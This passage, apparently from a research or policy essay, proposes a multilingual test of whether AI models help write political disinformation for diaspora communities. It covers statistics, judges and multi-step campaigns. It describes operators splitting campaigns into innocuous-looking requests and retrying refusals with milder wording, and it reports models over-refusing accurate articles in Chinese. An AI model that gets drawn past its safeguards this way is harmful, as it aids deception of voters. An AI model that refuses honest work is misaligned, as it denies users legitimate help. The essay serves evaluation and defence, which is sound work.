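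Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes another test, in which a version of the model without safeguards ran influence campaigns. This version scored within the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. The card's executive summary does not break down this result or the results for harmful requests by language.

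Google's figure is less informative because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* combines "multiple languages" into one automated safety score. That score changed by less than 0.2 percentage points from the previous model, but a fall in Korean and a rise in French could have cancelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also no longer Google's latest model, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

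OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. These are the right two things to measure, but a model can improve overall and still perform poorly in a particular language. OpenAI's earlier report on a safety classifier, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), tested multilingual performance with knowledge questions in 14 languages, but a classifier that answers a history question correctly in Hindi can still misjudge whether a Hindi request is harmful.

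### A test for diaspora content

The Korean study's four versions are a good starting point for a test of political content, but the test should also vary the format and the task. A model may treat a long article differently from a message meant for a family chat, and it may refuse to write a story that it would translate. A first test could compare two formats and two tasks.

| Feature | First version | Second version |
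|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Chinese |
| Country discussed | Canada | Taiwan |
| Format | 600-word article | Short message for a group chat |
| Task | Write from notes | Translate or polish a draft |

This gives 16 combinations, or cells. The Chinese cells about Canada would represent host-country politics, and those about Taiwan would represent homeland politics. Later rounds could add Spanish, Vietnamese or Tibetan, as well as Hindi in Latin letters.

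Adapting the invented story about Mei Tan for Taiwan would mean changing the promise as well as the name. Weekend language schools matter to Chinese Canadian parents, but closing them would mean little to voters in Taipei. An adapter might choose cram schools, where many Taiwanese children study in the evening. Someone who knows Taiwan would have to judge whether the new promise was as plausible and alarming as the original.

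Some rumours have no equivalent in other communities. The claim that Kenny Chiu's bill would force Chinese Canadians to register, for example, depended on their particular fears. The test therefore needs a second set of stories, written by members of each community and not adapted for the others. Researchers could not use these stories to compare languages directly, but could find failures that translated stories miss. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers, recommends tests written by native speakers for much the same reason, though its advice concerns weapons and cyberattacks.

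Every false story should have an accurate counterpart with the same subject, length and tone. Each request in the main test should include a short extract from the candidate's platform. The requested article would contradict the extract in the false version and agree with it in the accurate version. Without the extract, the test would mostly measure the model's general knowledge. Real operators will not supply such an extract, so a smaller set of requests should leave it out.

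Native speakers should score whether the model wrote the piece, whether it kept the false claim, and whether a local reader would find the result believable. With 400 false and 400 accurate requests in each of 16 cells, a single model would produce 12,800 answers to score. Two readers spending two minutes each on every answer would need more than a combined 850 hours.

An AI judge could do much of this work if people first checked its accuracy in each language. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute that used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. In that test, automated judges differed from human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. If a judge is checked only on English answers, its errors in other languages could create an apparent gap between languages or hide a real one.

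### What 400 requests per cell can show

The number of requests determines how small a difference the test can detect. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of requests. The margin is widest when p is 0.5, and with 400 requests it is 1.96 × 0.025, or about 5 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such cells is √2 times as large, or about 7 points.

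Suppose a model produces these results for articles about Canada.

| | English | Chinese | Difference and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| False articles written | 240 of 400 (60%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 10 points, give or take 6.6 |
| Accurate articles written | 380 of 400 (95%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 10 points, give or take 4.1 |

Both differences are larger than their margins, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The model writes false articles for Chinese speakers more often and also refuses more often to write accurate ones. A company that had seen only the first row might have made the model stricter in Chinese, which would have blocked even more honest work.

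If the Chinese rate for false articles had been 65%, the 5-point difference would have been within the margin of error. The company could not have concluded that the languages were equal, because its test was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. Halving the margin takes four times as many requests, or 1,600 per cell.

A matched design can reduce the margin of error without more requests, because it tests each story in both languages. Suppose the model wrote 220 of the false articles in both languages, 20 only in English and 60 only in Chinese. The totals are still 240 and 280, but the comparison depends on the 80 stories that had different outcomes. The margin of error for the 10-point difference falls from 6.6 to about 4.3 points.

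These calculations assume 400 separate stories. If the researchers wrote 20 stories and reworded each 20 times, answers to versions of the same story would tend to be similar, and the real margin of error would be much wider. With 55 stories per cell, about as many as GlobalLies had for each region, the margin for a difference can reach 19 points. The gap between English and Nepali requests about the United States was larger than that, but many of the smaller gaps were not.

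Testing whether the language gap itself changes with the country requires four cells, which raises the margin to about 10 points when the rates are near 50%. An unmatched test of this size could easily miss an effect like the 7.7 points found for K-EXAONE. Sixteen cells also allow 120 pairwise comparisons, and about six would look significant by chance even if the model treated every cell alike, so the researchers should choose a few comparisons in advance. Lee and colleagues corrected for testing 14 models, after which one of their three apparent interactions was no longer significant.

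### Several requests in a row

A test of single requests would miss the operators who split their campaigns into harmless-looking editing jobs, so each test campaign should contain a sequence of requests. The user might ask for a summary of a news article, then a comment in the voice of a worried parent, then the same comment in 40 different voices, and then a report on how the posts had performed. A matched harmless sequence could come from a language teacher who wants 40 short texts for reading practice.

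The test should record how far each user gets before the model stops helping. If a model refused one request in ten at random, about 59% of five-step campaigns would finish without a refusal. The other 41% would be refused at least once, but so would 41% of the teachers making five requests. A useful safeguard has to distinguish the campaigns from the teachers' requests as evidence builds up over the conversation.

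Operators can also retry a refused request. If a model writes a false article on 30% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks three times has about a 66% chance of getting at least one. The test should therefore repeat a sample of refused requests, both unchanged and with the milder wording a real operator might try next.

Outside researchers could run all of these tests on a model, but its developer would also need to test the whole product. Anthropic found that safety instructions on claude.ai improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, so results for the model alone may not reflect what users encounter. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the product separately, which would also show whether a failure in Chinese came from the model or from a classifier.

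Only the company can test its account reviews. It could give its investigators simulated accounts in each language, some belonging to covert operators and others to translators, campaign volunteers and exiled journalists. It could then count the operators they missed and the innocent users they banned. It should keep part of the test private so that later models cannot learn the answers, and replace the stories after each election.
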